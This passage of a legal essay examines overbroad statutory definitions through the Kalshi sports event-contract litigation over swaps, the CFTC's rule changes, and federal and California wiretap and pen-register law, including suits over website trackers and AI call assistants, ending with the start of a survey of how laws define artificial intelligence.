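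These exclusions came two years after the statute and have held up well. Judges on both sides of the later dispute over sports bets treated them as settled. It helped that neither agency wanted to supervise home insurance or heating oil.

The lists did not deal with wagers, and in 2012 there was little reason for them to, because a 1992 federal statute barred most states from authorizing sports betting. The Supreme Court struck that statute down in 2018, and by July 2025 nearly 40 states had legalized some form of sports betting.

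### The Special Rule on gaming

Dodd-Frank did mention gambling in one place, a provision on event contracts known as the Special Rule. Event contracts typically pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The CFTC "may determine" that such a contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, an activity that is illegal under federal or state law, or a similar activity. If the CFTC does so, exchanges may not list the contract.

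When Senator Blanche Lincoln explained the provision to the Senate in 2010, she said that it would be easy to construct an event contract around the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby or the Masters golf tournament, and that such contracts "would be used solely for gambling". Fifteen years later, Lincoln and other former members of Congress filed a brief supporting a company that sold them. Judge Jane Roth quoted Lincoln's 2010 explanation in her dissent in the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026).

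In 2011 the CFTC used its new power to issue Rule 40.11, which says that an exchange "shall not list" contracts that involve, relate to or reference gaming or the other named activities. The law firm Cahill points out that the rule did not define those activities or require the public-interest analysis that the statute calls for, so nearly every attempt to apply it has led to a dispute. The rule was also easy to get around, because an exchange can certify that its own new contract is legal and start trading it the next business day. If the CFTC does nothing, the contract stays on the market.

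Kalshi, an exchange for event contracts, got its federal license in 2020. Its customers buy "yes" or "no" positions on questions such as whether an earthquake will strike a certain city by a certain date. When Kalshi tried to offer contracts on elections, the CFTC prohibited them, partly because it said they involved gaming. Kalshi sued and won in September 2024. When the CFTC appealed, Kalshi argued that "gaming" in the Special Rule refers to games, not elections. Its lawyers told the court that the classic example of a gaming contract was one on a sporting event, because "Congress did not want sports betting to be conducted on derivatives markets."

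The CFTC dropped the appeal in May 2025 after a change of presidential administration, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm that has represented Nevada against Kalshi. Kalshi had already begun offering contracts on sports in January 2025, after a competitor started in December 2024.

### The same bet in two places

In *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026), the Ninth Circuit gives the example of a person who can bet at the Caesars sportsbook that the Las Vegas Raiders will win a game by more than 7.5 points, or buy a contract on the Kalshi app that pays if they do. Suppose the contract costs 40 cents and pays a dollar. A hundred contracts then cost $40 and return $100 if the Raiders cover the spread. A winning $40 bet at a sportsbook offering odds of 3 to 2 also returns $100, made up of the stake and $60 in winnings.

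Kalshi argues that the two transactions differ in how they come about. A sportsbook sets the odds and takes the other side of the bet, so it gains when the customer loses. Kalshi runs a market on which customers trade with one another, and it says it has no stake in who wins. The Ninth Circuit doubted part of this, because an affiliate called Kalshi Trading was a significant trader on the exchange. The court also thought the difference was irrelevant, because the definition of a swap concerns what a payment depends on, and in both cases the payment depends on the Raiders.

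Sports made up more than 90 percent of trades on Kalshi in 2025 and 95 percent of its revenue. It advertised "legal sports betting" in every state. In March 2025 Nevada and New Jersey each told it to stop because it had no license from either. New Jersey also bans bets on college games that involve its own teams or take place in the state, and Kalshi sold contracts on college sports.

Kalshi sued both states. The Commodity Exchange Act gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on a licensed exchange, so Kalshi argued that if sports contracts are swaps, federal law preempts (overrides) the states' gambling laws on that exchange. Prosecutors and employers pressed the broad reading in the computer crime cases, against people who wanted a narrow one. In the swap cases, a regulated company wants the broadest possible definition because the federal regulator is friendlier than the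 states, and the states point to the absurd consequences.

### The literal reading wins in New Jersey

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, ruled for Kalshi in April 2026 by 2 votes to 1. Judge David Porter's majority opinion went through the definition word by word. The statute requires only that an event be "associated with" a "potential" consequence. The outcome of a game can affect sponsors, advertisers, television networks, teams and communities. The majority therefore concluded that a contract on the outcome is a swap, and said the analysis "need not go further".

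New Jersey warned that this reading would put everything from bingo to ping-pong under the CFTC. The majority replied that the case concerned only trading on federally licensed exchanges. Kalshi had never claimed that federal law displaced all state gambling law, and the act expressly lets states apply their own statutes to transactions elsewhere, so New Jersey could still police ordinary sportsbooks. The majority added that if a far-fetched case did arise, the CFTC and SEC could use their power to "further define" swaps to exclude it, as they had excluded consumer transactions in 2012.

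The first reply shows only that states keep their authority over bets placed off the exchanges. But the definition of a swap does not depend on where people trade the contract. If a bet on the Raiders is a swap on Kalshi, the same bet is a swap at Caesars, and section 2(e) makes it illegal there under federal law, even if state law permits it.

In dissent, Roth described opening Kalshi's page for a football game between Carolina and Tampa Bay, where she could have bet on the winner, the point spread, the total score, or whether a certain player would score a touchdown. She found these offerings almost identical to those of the online sportsbooks DraftKings and FanDuel. She then applied the majority's definition of a swap to charity raffles and to a bet on a "friendly neighborhood ping pong match". The match would have a financial consequence because the winner of the bet gains money. Under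 that definition, she argued, anyone who gambled off a licensed exchange would commit a felony, which Congress could not have intended.

The majority accused Roth of piling "inference upon inference". Roth answered that she relied on no inferences and had applied the definition to the real world. She seems to be right, since her argument depends only on the definition and section 2(e), and the majority never explained why section 2(e) would not apply.

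However, Roth also conceded that Kalshi's contracts "fit comfortably" within the plain text. Rejecting that reading as absurd would have required the strong form of the absurdity canon, which overrides clear words, and she chose not to decide the question. She would have ruled for New Jersey on preemption, because courts presume that Congress does not displace state law in areas that states have traditionally governed, such as gambling. She added that Rule 40.11 already forbade Kalshi's contracts, and that an agency's failure to enforce its own rule cannot override state law.

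### The Ninth Circuit looks for a limit

On August 28, 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled the other way, and all three judges agreed on the result. Nevada's federal trial judge, Andrew Gordon, had protected Kalshi with an injunction, then changed his mind and dissolved it. The appeals court upheld that decision for sports contracts and sent the question of election contracts back to Gordon.

Judge Ryan Nelson's opinion began with the meaning of "event". Some dictionaries support Kalshi by defining an event as anything that happens, and some even define it as an outcome, though they mark that second meaning as archaic or rare. Nelson wrote that people do not call the margin of a football team's victory an event. In Gordon's version of the distinction between events and outcomes, the Super Bowl is an event, and whether it takes place concerns its occurrence. Who wins is an outcome, which the statute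 does not mention.

The distinction between an occurrence and an outcome is a weak limiting principle. Almost any outcome can be reworded as an occurrence. For example, "the Raiders win by eight" describes something that happens. The distinction could also exclude contracts that everybody agrees are swaps, since a borrower's default is in a sense the outcome of a loan, and a rise in interest rates is the outcome of a central bank's meeting. It matches how people talk, which counts for something in reading a statute, but it would not help a lawyer much in classifying a new contract.

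The panel's reading of "associated with" matters more. Following Gordon, it held that the event must be inherently connected with an economic consequence, and that effects further downstream don't count. A default or a drought costs somebody money by its nature, while a touchdown does so only through other people's reactions. The court reasoned that without this limit the phrase would exclude nothing, because practically every event has some potential economic effect, as Kalshi itself had argued. The rest of the definition supports the narrower reading because it refers almost entirely to financial measures and instruments.

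This test also has hard cases. In 2022 Jim McIngvale, who owns a Houston furniture chain, promised customers refunds if the Astros won the World Series, then bet millions of dollars on them to win. The result had as direct a commercial consequence for his business as a hailstorm has for a farmer. But such cases are rare, and McIngvale covered the risk at sportsbooks.

The absurd-consequences argument was that section 2(e) applies to anyone who enters into a swap off an exchange, so on Kalshi's reading every customer who places a sports bet at Caesars, "or anywhere else for that matter", violates the act. The Third Circuit had called the ping-pong example far-fetched. The Ninth Circuit answered that Kalshi already offered contracts on table tennis matches, and could do so only by certifying those contracts as lawful derivatives. It added that nothing in the statute distinguished those matches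 from a game between neighbors.

The panel also rejected the idea that the CFTC could exclude the odd cases later. If only a regulation keeps bingo out, it reasoned, then Congress must have put bingo in. This argument proves a little too much, because the same is true of insurance. A house fire is inherently connected with a financial loss, so homeowner's insurance falls within part (ii) even on the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading, and only the 2012 rule excludes it. Congress evidently did write some absurd cases into the definition and trust the agencies to remove them. The stronger argument is about scale. It is plausible that Congress left the agencies to exclude warranties and heating oil, but much less plausible that it made the country's sportsbooks illegal without anyone noticing.

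Nelson added that Congress would not have hidden so large a change in a Wall Street reform bill, and that the major questions doctrine supported the same conclusion. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024, under rules made by states and tribes.

### If they are swaps, are they legal?

The Ninth Circuit's second ground for ruling against Kalshi was that even if sports contracts were swaps, Rule 40.11 would prohibit them, because it provides that an exchange "shall not list" contracts involving gaming. Kalshi and the CFTC, which supported it, argued that the rule allowed such contracts unless the agency acted to remove them, and that sports contracts did not involve gaming. Citing *Loper Bright*, the court gave the agency's view no deference. It also quoted Kalshi's own 2024 statement that a contract on a sporting event was the classic example of one involving gaming.

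It tested Kalshi's theory with life insurance. Under Kalshi's argument, if the company certified and listed a contract that paid out on somebody's death, and the CFTC did not respond, all fifty states would lose their power to regulate that contract. Nobody, including Kalshi, believed they would. This hypothetical is better than the ping-pong match because it exposes the weak step in Kalshi's case, which is that a private company's certification, followed by an agency's silence, would set aside state law.

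Judge Kenneth Lee joined in the result and largely agreed with Nelson about the text. Lee thought few people would call the New York Mets' latest defeat an event, and that its economic effect might be limited to the extra beer fans drank. But the Special Rule made Lee hesitate. Under it, the CFTC "may" find a gaming contract to be against the public interest, which suggests the agency may also decide not to. Congress seems to have assumed that some gaming contracts could lawfully trade on an exchange. Lee suggested that contracts on some unique sports events might qualify. Neither side had pressed the point. Kalshi couldn't easily rely on the agency's discretion when the agency had used it to ban gaming contracts, and Nevada had no reason to raise a provision that complicated its case. Lee left the question open because Rule 40.11 had not been repealed.

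The Special Rule is the best evidence for Kalshi. If a bet on a game can never be a swap, it is hard to see why Congress gave the CFTC power to ban contracts on games. Congress may have added the word "gaming" as a precaution, as Lincoln's speech suggests. A legislature that fears its definition is too loose may well list things it wants the agency to be able to ban, without having decided that the definition covers them. But if Congress meant to forbid these contracts, saying that the CFTC "may" ban them was a poor way to do it.

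The two appeals courts also applied different standards to requests for an injunction. The Third Circuit required Kalshi to show only a reasonable chance of winning, which can be less than even, while the Ninth Circuit required it to show that it was likely to succeed. Neither ruling is a final judgment, but the two courts disagreed directly on what the words mean.

### After the split

Trial judges have divided as well. Judges in Tennessee and Arizona blocked their states from enforcing gambling laws against Kalshi, while judges in Maryland, Ohio and New York refused to. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia filed a joint brief supporting Nevada. By November 2026, when the law professor Steve Vladeck wrote about the litigation in *Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, a third federal appeals court had ruled. The Third and Ninth Circuits had already disagreed, so no third ruling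 could settle the question, and the Supreme Court now has petitions to take it up.

The CFTC has meanwhile been rewriting the rules the judges relied on. In June 2024, under the previous administration, it proposed to specify which event contracts fell within the Special Rule and were contrary to the public interest. It withdrew that proposal on February 4, 2026. Mayer Brown reports that the agency wanted to reconsider the matter in light of the states' actions and the litigation over its exclusive jurisdiction.

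On June 10, 2026, the CFTC issued a new proposal. Under the proposal's definition, quoted in DeFi Rate's *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming*, gaming is an activity that people typically engage in for recreation or to entertain others, that has rules, and that has measurable outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. Football and roulette both meet that definition. An election does not, because candidates don't run for recreation or to entertain others.

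The agency had thus stopped denying that sports contracts involve gaming, but it did not propose to ban them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations*, the proposal would generally allow contracts on final scores, point differentials and the performance of individual players. Legal experts told O'Boyle (2026) that the change of position may have been shrewd. If the agency calls sports contracts gaming and then reviews them, it can say that it regulates them, which helps its argument for keeping the states out.

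Holland & Knight (2026) noted that under the proposal, a 90-day review of a contract would count as concluded if the CFTC issued no adverse order. The existing rule required an order approving or disapproving the contract. Mondaq's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* noted that the agency did not read the existing Rule 40.11 as a blanket prohibition. The Ninth Circuit drew the opposite conclusion from the same proposal, reasoning that the rule would not need amending if it did not already bar gaming contracts.

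On October 9, six weeks after the Ninth Circuit's decision, the CFTC addressed the definition of a swap in two rules, described in Tupikova's *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (2026). One, a proposal, would add event contracts to the definition. The other, an interim final rule, which an agency can issue without first taking public comment, excludes licensed sportsbooks. Together they would make the Raiders contract a swap on Kalshi but not the same bet at Caesars. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reported that the agency meant to affirm its view that prediction markets are outside the states' authority.

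Then, on December 4, the CFTC approved the final version of the June proposal. The final rule amends Rule 40.11 and adds an appendix on contracts involving the activities named in the Special Rule, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). It replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, which means February 2027 at the earliest.

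The change removes one of the two grounds for the Ninth Circuit's decision. The panel said that Rule 40.11 barred Kalshi's contracts until the agency amended the rule, which it has now done. Once the amendment takes effect, Lee's open question about the CFTC's discretion will need an answer. The panel's main holding, that bets on games are not swaps, doesn't depend on the rule and still stands.

### What delegation is worth

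Agencies with delegated authority settled the question of insurance in two years, while the courts took 35 years to settle the question of false names on websites. Agencies can also draw finer distinctions than a judge can. A court has to give "event" one meaning throughout the definition, but an agency can write one test for insurance and another for warranties.

But an agency can also use its power to refine a definition to defend a broad reading. In 2012 the agencies used that power to exclude cases they did not want. Since 2025 the CFTC has wanted sports contracts, and the power that let it exclude heating oil is now its best argument for including contracts on touchdowns. The broad reading gives the CFTC sole control of a large and growing business, and it can answer every embarrassing example with another exclusion. The October carve-out for sportsbooks, for example, disposes of the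 claim that everyone who bets at Caesars is breaking federal law, but leaves Kalshi's products within the definition.

The result also depends on who runs the agency. The CFTC banned gaming contracts in 2011, proposed in 2024 to specify which event contracts were prohibited, and by 2026 was in court defending the companies that sold them. Congress did not amend the statute in that time. A future commission could reverse the policy again, and by then millions of customers and several public companies would have an interest in stopping it.

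Courts can still check the agency, but *Loper Bright* left express delegations of authority in place, and the power to "further define" a term is one. If the CFTC finalizes its October proposal, it will argue that sports contracts are swaps because it has validly defined them that way. States can answer that the power to further define a term lets the agency clarify it, but not take over an industry that Congress left to the states. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide this question because the CFTC had not yet used that power on sports contracts.

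Even the October exclusion may not cover the judges' original example of two neighbors who bet on their own ping-pong match. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Two CFTC Swap Rules* (2026), a machine-written analysis, the exclusion requires a state or tribal license and does not apply to a product whose terms the parties negotiate individually. The neighbors have no license and negotiate the terms themselves. The CFTC has shown no interest in pursuing them, but on the literal reading of the statute their bet is still an illegal swap.

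## Wiretap law: is every website an illegal listening device?

The dispute over sports bets began when a regulator changed its mind, but wiretap law has no regulator with power to refine its definitions. Judges apply the words, and people who say someone intercepted their communications can usually sue. The federal statute has worked for decades with very broad definitions because Congress paired them with broad exceptions. California adopted similar words with fewer exceptions and lets plaintiffs recover $5,000 per violation. By mid-2026 they had filed about 4,000 suits there, most of them over ordinary website functions.

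Congress passed the federal Wiretap Act in 1968 to protect telephone calls and private conversations, and extended it in 1986 to email and other data. Intentionally intercepting a communication is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. An "electronic communication" is, with a few exclusions, "any transfer of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds, data, or intelligence of any nature" by means such as wire or radio. Intercepting a communication means acquiring its contents with a device, and a "device" is, broadly, anything that can be used to intercept one.

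Without the exceptions, these definitions would make it illegal to read an email, because the message is a transfer of writing, the laptop can acquire its contents, and the reader opens it on purpose.

### Exceptions as broad as the definitions

The most important exception is for consent. A private person may intercept a communication if they are a party to it or if one party has agreed beforehand. The recipient of an email is a party, and so is someone who records their own phone call. The exception does not apply if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a tort.

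This exception settles most federal cases against websites. A newspaper that lets an advertising company watch what its readers click on is a party to the communication and has consented. Patients who sue hospitals over website trackers therefore try to show that the hospital had an unlawful purpose, such as disclosing medical information.

Congress also limited the word "device" by excluding hearing aids that correct a person's hearing "to not better than normal" and telephone equipment used in the ordinary course of business. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), an employer that monitored sales calls had listened to an employee discussing a job interview with a friend. The Eleventh Circuit held that a supervisor may listen to a personal call only long enough to find out that it is personal.

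That limit works for telephones because it ties the listening to a business reason. It is harder to apply to an internet company, since nearly everything it does for money is in the ordinary course of its business. Google relied on the exception when Gmail users sued it for scanning their messages to choose advertisements. In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh rejected the defense, reading the exception to cover only interception that helps deliver the email or is incidental to delivering it.

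### Google's cars and other people's Wi-Fi

Another exception allows anyone to intercept electronic communications that are "readily accessible to the general public". *Joffe v. Google* (2013) centered on this exception, where the absurd results came from a broad exception rather than a broad prohibition.

Between 2007 and 2010, the cars that photographed streets for Google's Street View also recorded about 600 gigabytes of data passing over unencrypted home and business Wi-Fi networks, including emails and passwords. Google apologized, and people whose data it had collected sued.

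Google based its defense on the Wiretap Act's definition of a "readily accessible" radio communication, which covers any signal outside a few protected groups, such as encrypted signals. Wi-Fi uses radio waves and these networks were unencrypted, so Google argued that anyone was free to record their signals.

Judge Jay Bybee, writing for the Ninth Circuit, held that a "radio communication" is a mainly auditory broadcast, because nobody describes checking a bank statement over Wi-Fi as radio communication. He then considered someone who emails a sensitive attachment from a secure home network to a doctor or lawyer whose network has no password. On Google's reading, a stranger could park outside the recipient's office and lawfully capture the attachment, and the sender could do nothing to prevent it. Bybee thought Congress could not have intended that.

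The narrower reading had awkward cases too. Television is not mainly auditory, so it would fall outside the special definition. Using an ordinary TV antenna still wouldn't be wiretapping, because a broadcast is readily accessible to the public in the everyday sense of those words, and the exception therefore covers it. The other case was people who use a neighbor's open Wi-Fi. In its first opinion, in September 2013, the court answered that they don't normally capture and decode what other people are sending.

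That answer was part of a passage holding that Wi-Fi data is not readily accessible in the everyday sense either. The court withdrew the passage in December and left the question to the trial judge, who never had to decide it because Google agreed in 2019 to settle the case for $13 million. Security researchers who capture Wi-Fi traffic to find weaknesses still had no clear answer on whether they were wiretapping.

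### A police statute with a cash remedy

California's Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) dates from 1967 and is stricter than the federal act because it generally requires the consent of every party. Section 631 covers wiretapping, and section 632 covers recording confidential conversations. In 2015 the legislature added rules on pen registers, which originally recorded the numbers a telephone dialed, and trap and trace devices, which record where incoming calls come from.

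*Explaining pen register* (Rijo, 2026) traces the wording of these rules to federal law. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police need no warrant to record the numbers a suspect dials, because the suspect has already given them to the telephone company. Congress responded in 1986 by requiring a court order, though an easy one to get. In 2001 it widened the definition to cover the internet by adding the words "routing", "addressing" and "process". California copied that version almost word for word, and its legislators discussed it only as a law enforcement measure.

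The legislature placed the new pen-register rules in the same chapter as the 1967 act, where section 637.2 already let any person injured by a violation sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. A plaintiff need not prove any loss. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) later concluded that the legislature had given little if any thought to how the rules would apply online or combine with this right to sue.

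### From an IP address to a claim for $5,000

California defines a pen register as "a device or process that records or decodes dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" from the equipment that sends a communication, but not the communication's contents. Section 638.51 forbids anyone to install or use one without a court order. A plaintiff can fit a website to those words as follows:

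1. A person opens a web page. The browser sends the site a request, which is an electronic communication.
2. The request carries the visitor's IP address, the number that tells the site where to send the page. That is addressing information.
3. The page contains a short script from an advertising or analytics company, which makes the browser send the IP address to that company as well. The company records it.
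4. The script is a "process", even if it isn't a device.
5. The site's owner put the script on the page, and so installed it, without a court order.

None of these steps involves a telephone, a police officer or any harm to the visitor. The argument also seems to work without the advertising company, because a website's own server usually logs IP addresses, and the logging software is also a process that records addressing information. As Inside Class Actions' *Court Holds CIPA's Pen Register Provision Does Not Impose Liability* (2024) points out, websites cannot load unless an IP address is transmitted. On the broadest reading, almost everyone who runs a website that Californians visit is committing an offense that carries up to a year in jail.

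### Why the suits came by the thousand

The first wave of California suits over websites relied mainly on section 631, which requires proof that someone tried to learn the contents of a communication. A pen-register claim needs only addressing data, so lawyers could find new defendants by visiting websites and reuse one complaint against any site with a common tracker.

The fixed payment made such claims worth bringing. If every visit counts as a violation, a site with 200 Californian visitors a day incurs $1 million in liability daily. The *Los Angeles Times* faced theoretical liability in the billions over trackers that collected IP addresses. According to Law360's *LA Times Gets OK For $3.85M Privacy Deal With Web Visitors*, it settled for $3.85 million, which equals the fixed payment for 770 violations.

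Small businesses were usually better off settling for a few thousand dollars, because a lawyer's first motion could cost more. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, a business group lobbying to change the law, told the legislature that the number of suits had risen from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 eighteen months later, and that tens of thousands of other organizations had received letters demanding money. In one of its examples, a solo lawyer pursued about 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento for a single client, who was also a lawyer. Neither had been a customer of any of the companies. The group chose the worst cases, but the committee accepted its main point and called the pen-register rules a "poster child for abusive lawsuits".

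### Federal judges read the words, state judges the history

The broad reading first succeeded in *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), against an unsympathetic defendant. Kochava, a data broker, gave app developers a software kit that, according to the plaintiff, secretly collected users' locations for Kochava to sell. A federal judge in San Diego observed that the definition is specific about the kind of data but "vague and inclusive" about the tool. The judge concluded that courts should therefore look at what the tool does, and that software identifying people by a unique "fingerprint" of their device can count as a process under the definition.

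*Shah v. Fandom* (2024) applied this reasoning to an ordinary website, the gaming site GameSpot. Fandom, which owns GameSpot, argued that visitors necessarily reveal their IP addresses to any site they open. Judge Rita Lin answered that agreeing to give GameSpot an address is different from agreeing to give it to the companies whose trackers GameSpot installs. This distinction protects a site that only logs its own visitors. Judge Charles Breyer drew the same line in *Fregosa v. Mashable* (2025), a case about trackers that Mashable had allegedly embedded to help outside companies profile its readers.

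The principle still leaves most commercial websites exposed, as Lin recognized. She accepted that the suit might "unsettle the basic operating rules of the Internet". But she reasoned that the legislature had written the statute broadly to require consent for this kind of tracking, and that only the legislature could narrow it. Most federal judges in California agreed. According to Holland & Knight (2026), Breyer refused to let a digital content company appeal the question early because he found no substantial disagreement among those judges.

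State trial judges mostly rejected the broad reading. In *Casillas v. Transitions Optical* (2024), the court held that the statute does not "criminalize the process by which all websites communicate with all users". In *Rodriguez v. Ink America* (2025), the court concluded from the act's structure and history that the 2015 rules were aimed at the kind of surveillance done on telephones. It added that the broad reading would nullify California's 2018 consumer privacy law, which lets businesses collect data until a customer opts out. In May 2026, Judge Gary Roberts dismissed a similar claim for good in *Blaker v. NetScout*. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court relied on neighboring sections about court orders, which refer to attaching a pen register to a "telephone line".

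The telephone-line argument is the state judges' best textual point, but the sections it relies on tell the police how to get an order, while the definition itself mentions electronic communications and processes. By 2015 federal courts had already applied the same definition to email, and a legislature that copies a definition normally adopts its settled meaning.

### Variety Media and the direction of an address

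The question reached the California Court of Appeal in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*. Sean Rose sued the entertainment magazine *Variety* because its website installed trackers that sent visitors' IP addresses to data brokers. Rose's lawyers denied that their reading of the law would make the internet illegal. They argued that a website can ask its visitors for consent, and that plaintiffs must plead facts showing they did not give it.

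This limit has some force. Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Same CIPA Uncertainty* reports that in October 2025 a federal judge dismissed *Perez v. Romantix Online* because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged that they were unaware of practices described in the site's privacy policy. But the pen-register section's exception for consent covers only providers of communications services, so judges have to look elsewhere for a defense for everyone else. Pleading rules also help only defendants who fight in court, not a plumber who pays after receiving the first letter.

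The appeals court rejected the telephone-only reading in an August 2026 ruling that was still tentative at the start of October. The legislature had wanted to let California's police comply with federal law, which already covered the internet, while adding the stronger protection that the state constitution requires. Leaving out the internet would have defeated that purpose and exposed officers to federal liability. The court also declined to apply lenity, because it found the text clear enough and thought that years of federal rulings had given fair warning.

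Rose nevertheless lost on the complaint as written. Historically, a pen register recorded the number a person called, while a trap and trace device recorded where a call came from. The court therefore tentatively held that a pen register must capture information likely to identify a communication's destination, but a visitor's IP address identifies the source.

This is a better limiting principle than restricting the statute to telephone lines, because it comes from the contrast between two neighboring definitions and keeps the statute useful for the internet. Still, it may not stop many suits. The court allowed Rose to amend the complaint to rely on other data the trackers record, such as a field naming the page the visitor was on. A plaintiff who cannot call the IP address a destination could also try the other definition, which covers devices that identify the source of incoming signals.

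### The older section on contents

Section 631 raises fewer absurd cases because it protects the contents of communications. In litigation over Meta's Pixel, a piece of tracking code, a federal court treated web addresses containing words such as "colitis" and log-in clicks as contents because they were part of what patients were telling their hospitals.

The requirement that somebody read the contents while they are "in transit" has caused more trouble. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (October 2025), a woman who had visited a treatment provider's website sued over its use of the Meta Pixel. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that "the language of CIPA is a total mess" and that judges should not contort themselves to fit such conduct into a 1967 wiretapping statute. Because CIPA is a criminal statute, he applied the rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguity in the defendant's favor, even though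 the suit was civil. The evidence showed that Meta had not read or tried to read the messages in transit, and the clinic won.

The narrow reading had a real drawback here, because the outside company received information about a woman's visits to an eating-disorder clinic. That is much closer to the harm the 1967 legislature worried about than a bakery's visitor statistics are. The narrow reading also lets a company avoid section 631 by storing the data first and analyzing it a moment later.

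### Senate Bill 690

Senate Bill 690 would originally have exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's main prohibitions, including those on recording calls. It passed the state Senate 35-0 in 2025 but stalled in the Assembly after labor leaders and advocates for domestic violence victims objected, according to Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026). The Assembly committee thought the exemption could shield highly offensive intrusions, and the bill's author, Senator Anna Caballero, agreed to a much narrower version. Both houses passed that version on August 28, 2026, with no votes against, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30.

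From January 1, 2027, only the state attorney general may sue a private business under section 638.51 over conduct on a website or app. The change also applies retroactively to actions begun on or after January 1, 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026). Older private suits can continue. Rose sued in 2025, so Rose may have persuaded an appeals court to adopt a broad reading that Rose can no longer use.

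The legislature did not change the definition of a pen register. Installing one without an order is still a crime, as WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) stresses, and a future attorney general could pursue websites more actively. Newsom's signing message, quoted in Rijo's *Newsom bans one kind of private web tracking lawsuit* (2026), referred to small businesses that "unwittingly" installed tracking software, but the new law protects companies of any size. Opponents told CalMatters (2026) that the attorney general lacks the resources to take over enforcement and that the retroactive clause could defeat important cases against Silicon Valley firms.

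Plaintiffs' lawyers have already moved to other claims. In *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026) describe suits under section 631, the federal Wiretap Act and fraud law. Some of the fraud suits concern cookie banners that fail to honor a visitor's refusal, including banners that businesses had put up to protect themselves from CIPA claims.

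### Nobody to hold back

Private plaintiffs filed thousands of wiretap suits based on the absurd reading, in which an ordinary website is an illegal listening device. The Justice Department could limit prosecutions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act with its 2022 charging policy, but no official could have issued such a policy to California's plaintiffs, each of whom stood to gain $5,000 or more from a violation that an official would have ignored.

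The federal definition of a pen register has covered addressing information and processes since 2001, in nearly the same words as California's. But the federal statute gives private persons no right to sue, and no comparable wave of cases against websites followed. California's attorney general has been able to prosecute website owners since 2016 but, according to WilmerHale, has not focused on them. Official enforcement of this definition has therefore done website owners almost no harm, while private lawsuits have been very expensive for them. Senate Bill 690 leaves enforcement to one official, which gives website owners about the same protection as federal law but also makes them equally dependent on official restraint.

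The legislature fixed the problem a little over three years after *Greenley*, but the fix treats Kochava and the Sacramento plumbers alike. Requiring plaintiffs to show harm, or lowering the payment for a first violation, would have reduced the incentive to sue over trivial cases while still letting people sue a data broker that sells their location data.

### Assistants that listen to calls

Senate Bill 690 also does not affect the suits over AI assistants, which mostly rely on sections 631 and 632. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued over a Google product that transcribes calls and suggests replies to the human agent. Verizon's consent would normally be enough under federal law, but California also requires the caller's consent.

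Google's main defense was that its software was merely Verizon's tool, much like a tape recorder, so Google was not an outsider to the call. Section 631 doesn't punish a party for listening to its own conversation. Federal judges in California have used two tests to decide whether a vendor is an outsider. Under the one applied in *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a vendor counts as part of its client unless it uses the data for its own purposes. Under the other, a vendor is an outsider if it could use the data that way, even if it doesn't.

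In *Shah*, Judge Lin chose the capability test and let the case proceed. Section 631 punishes reading a communication and using what one has learned from it as separate wrongs, so requiring proof of use for both would make the ban on reading redundant. The plaintiffs also pointed to Google's terms, which let it train its models on the calls if its client gave permission.

The capability test is easy to turn into an absurd-consequences argument. Nearly every company that hosts voicemail or transcribes calls could technically use the calls it handles, so a business that outsources its telephone system might owe $5,000 for each call. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), another federal court let a woman's claim proceed after she called Domino's to order a pizza and reached an AI assistant run by another company.

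Plaintiffs' better reply is that covering these calls is not absurd. Someone giving an address and card number to a pizza shop may well want to know that a second company is listening, and the business can tell them in one sentence at the start of the call. A website cannot give notice before it receives an IP address, because a browser has to send the address before the site can display anything, including a request for consent. The simple remedy for calls makes the broad reading of section 631 easier to defend than the broad reading of the pen-register rules, although the fixed payments create the same incentive to sue over a forgotten announcement.

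Suits over typed conversations have a weaker legal basis. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ruled against a customer who had used a shoe company's website chat, which ran on another firm's software. Bybee, who also wrote *Joffe*, said in a concurrence that California had amended CIPA several times for cordless and cellular phones but never updated section 631 for the internet, and that judges should not do so themselves. Newsom has asked the legislature to take up the older sections in 2027. The legislature's earlier attempt to amend section 631 together with the pen-register rules stalled in 2025.

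## General definitions of AI: is a calculator artificial intelligence?

While legislators were still drafting AI statutes, critics asked whether a pocket calculator would count as artificial intelligence. In computer fraud, derivatives and wiretap law, courts found such odd cases after the statutes were in force.

The broadest survey of the wording is Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (*Wayne Law Review*, 2025), which covers one hundred documents from sixty-two countries and international bodies. Weitzel found them through news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and country-by-country searches, and does not claim to have found everything. Weitzel coded the definitions by hand, word by word, and grouped words with similar meanings, such as "learning" and "adapting".

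Thirty-two of the documents contain no definition. Fifty-four mention autonomy or decision-making, 46 mention learning or adapting, and 42 mention a system's output. Thirty-six compare the machine with a human, and 31 refer to inference or reasoning.

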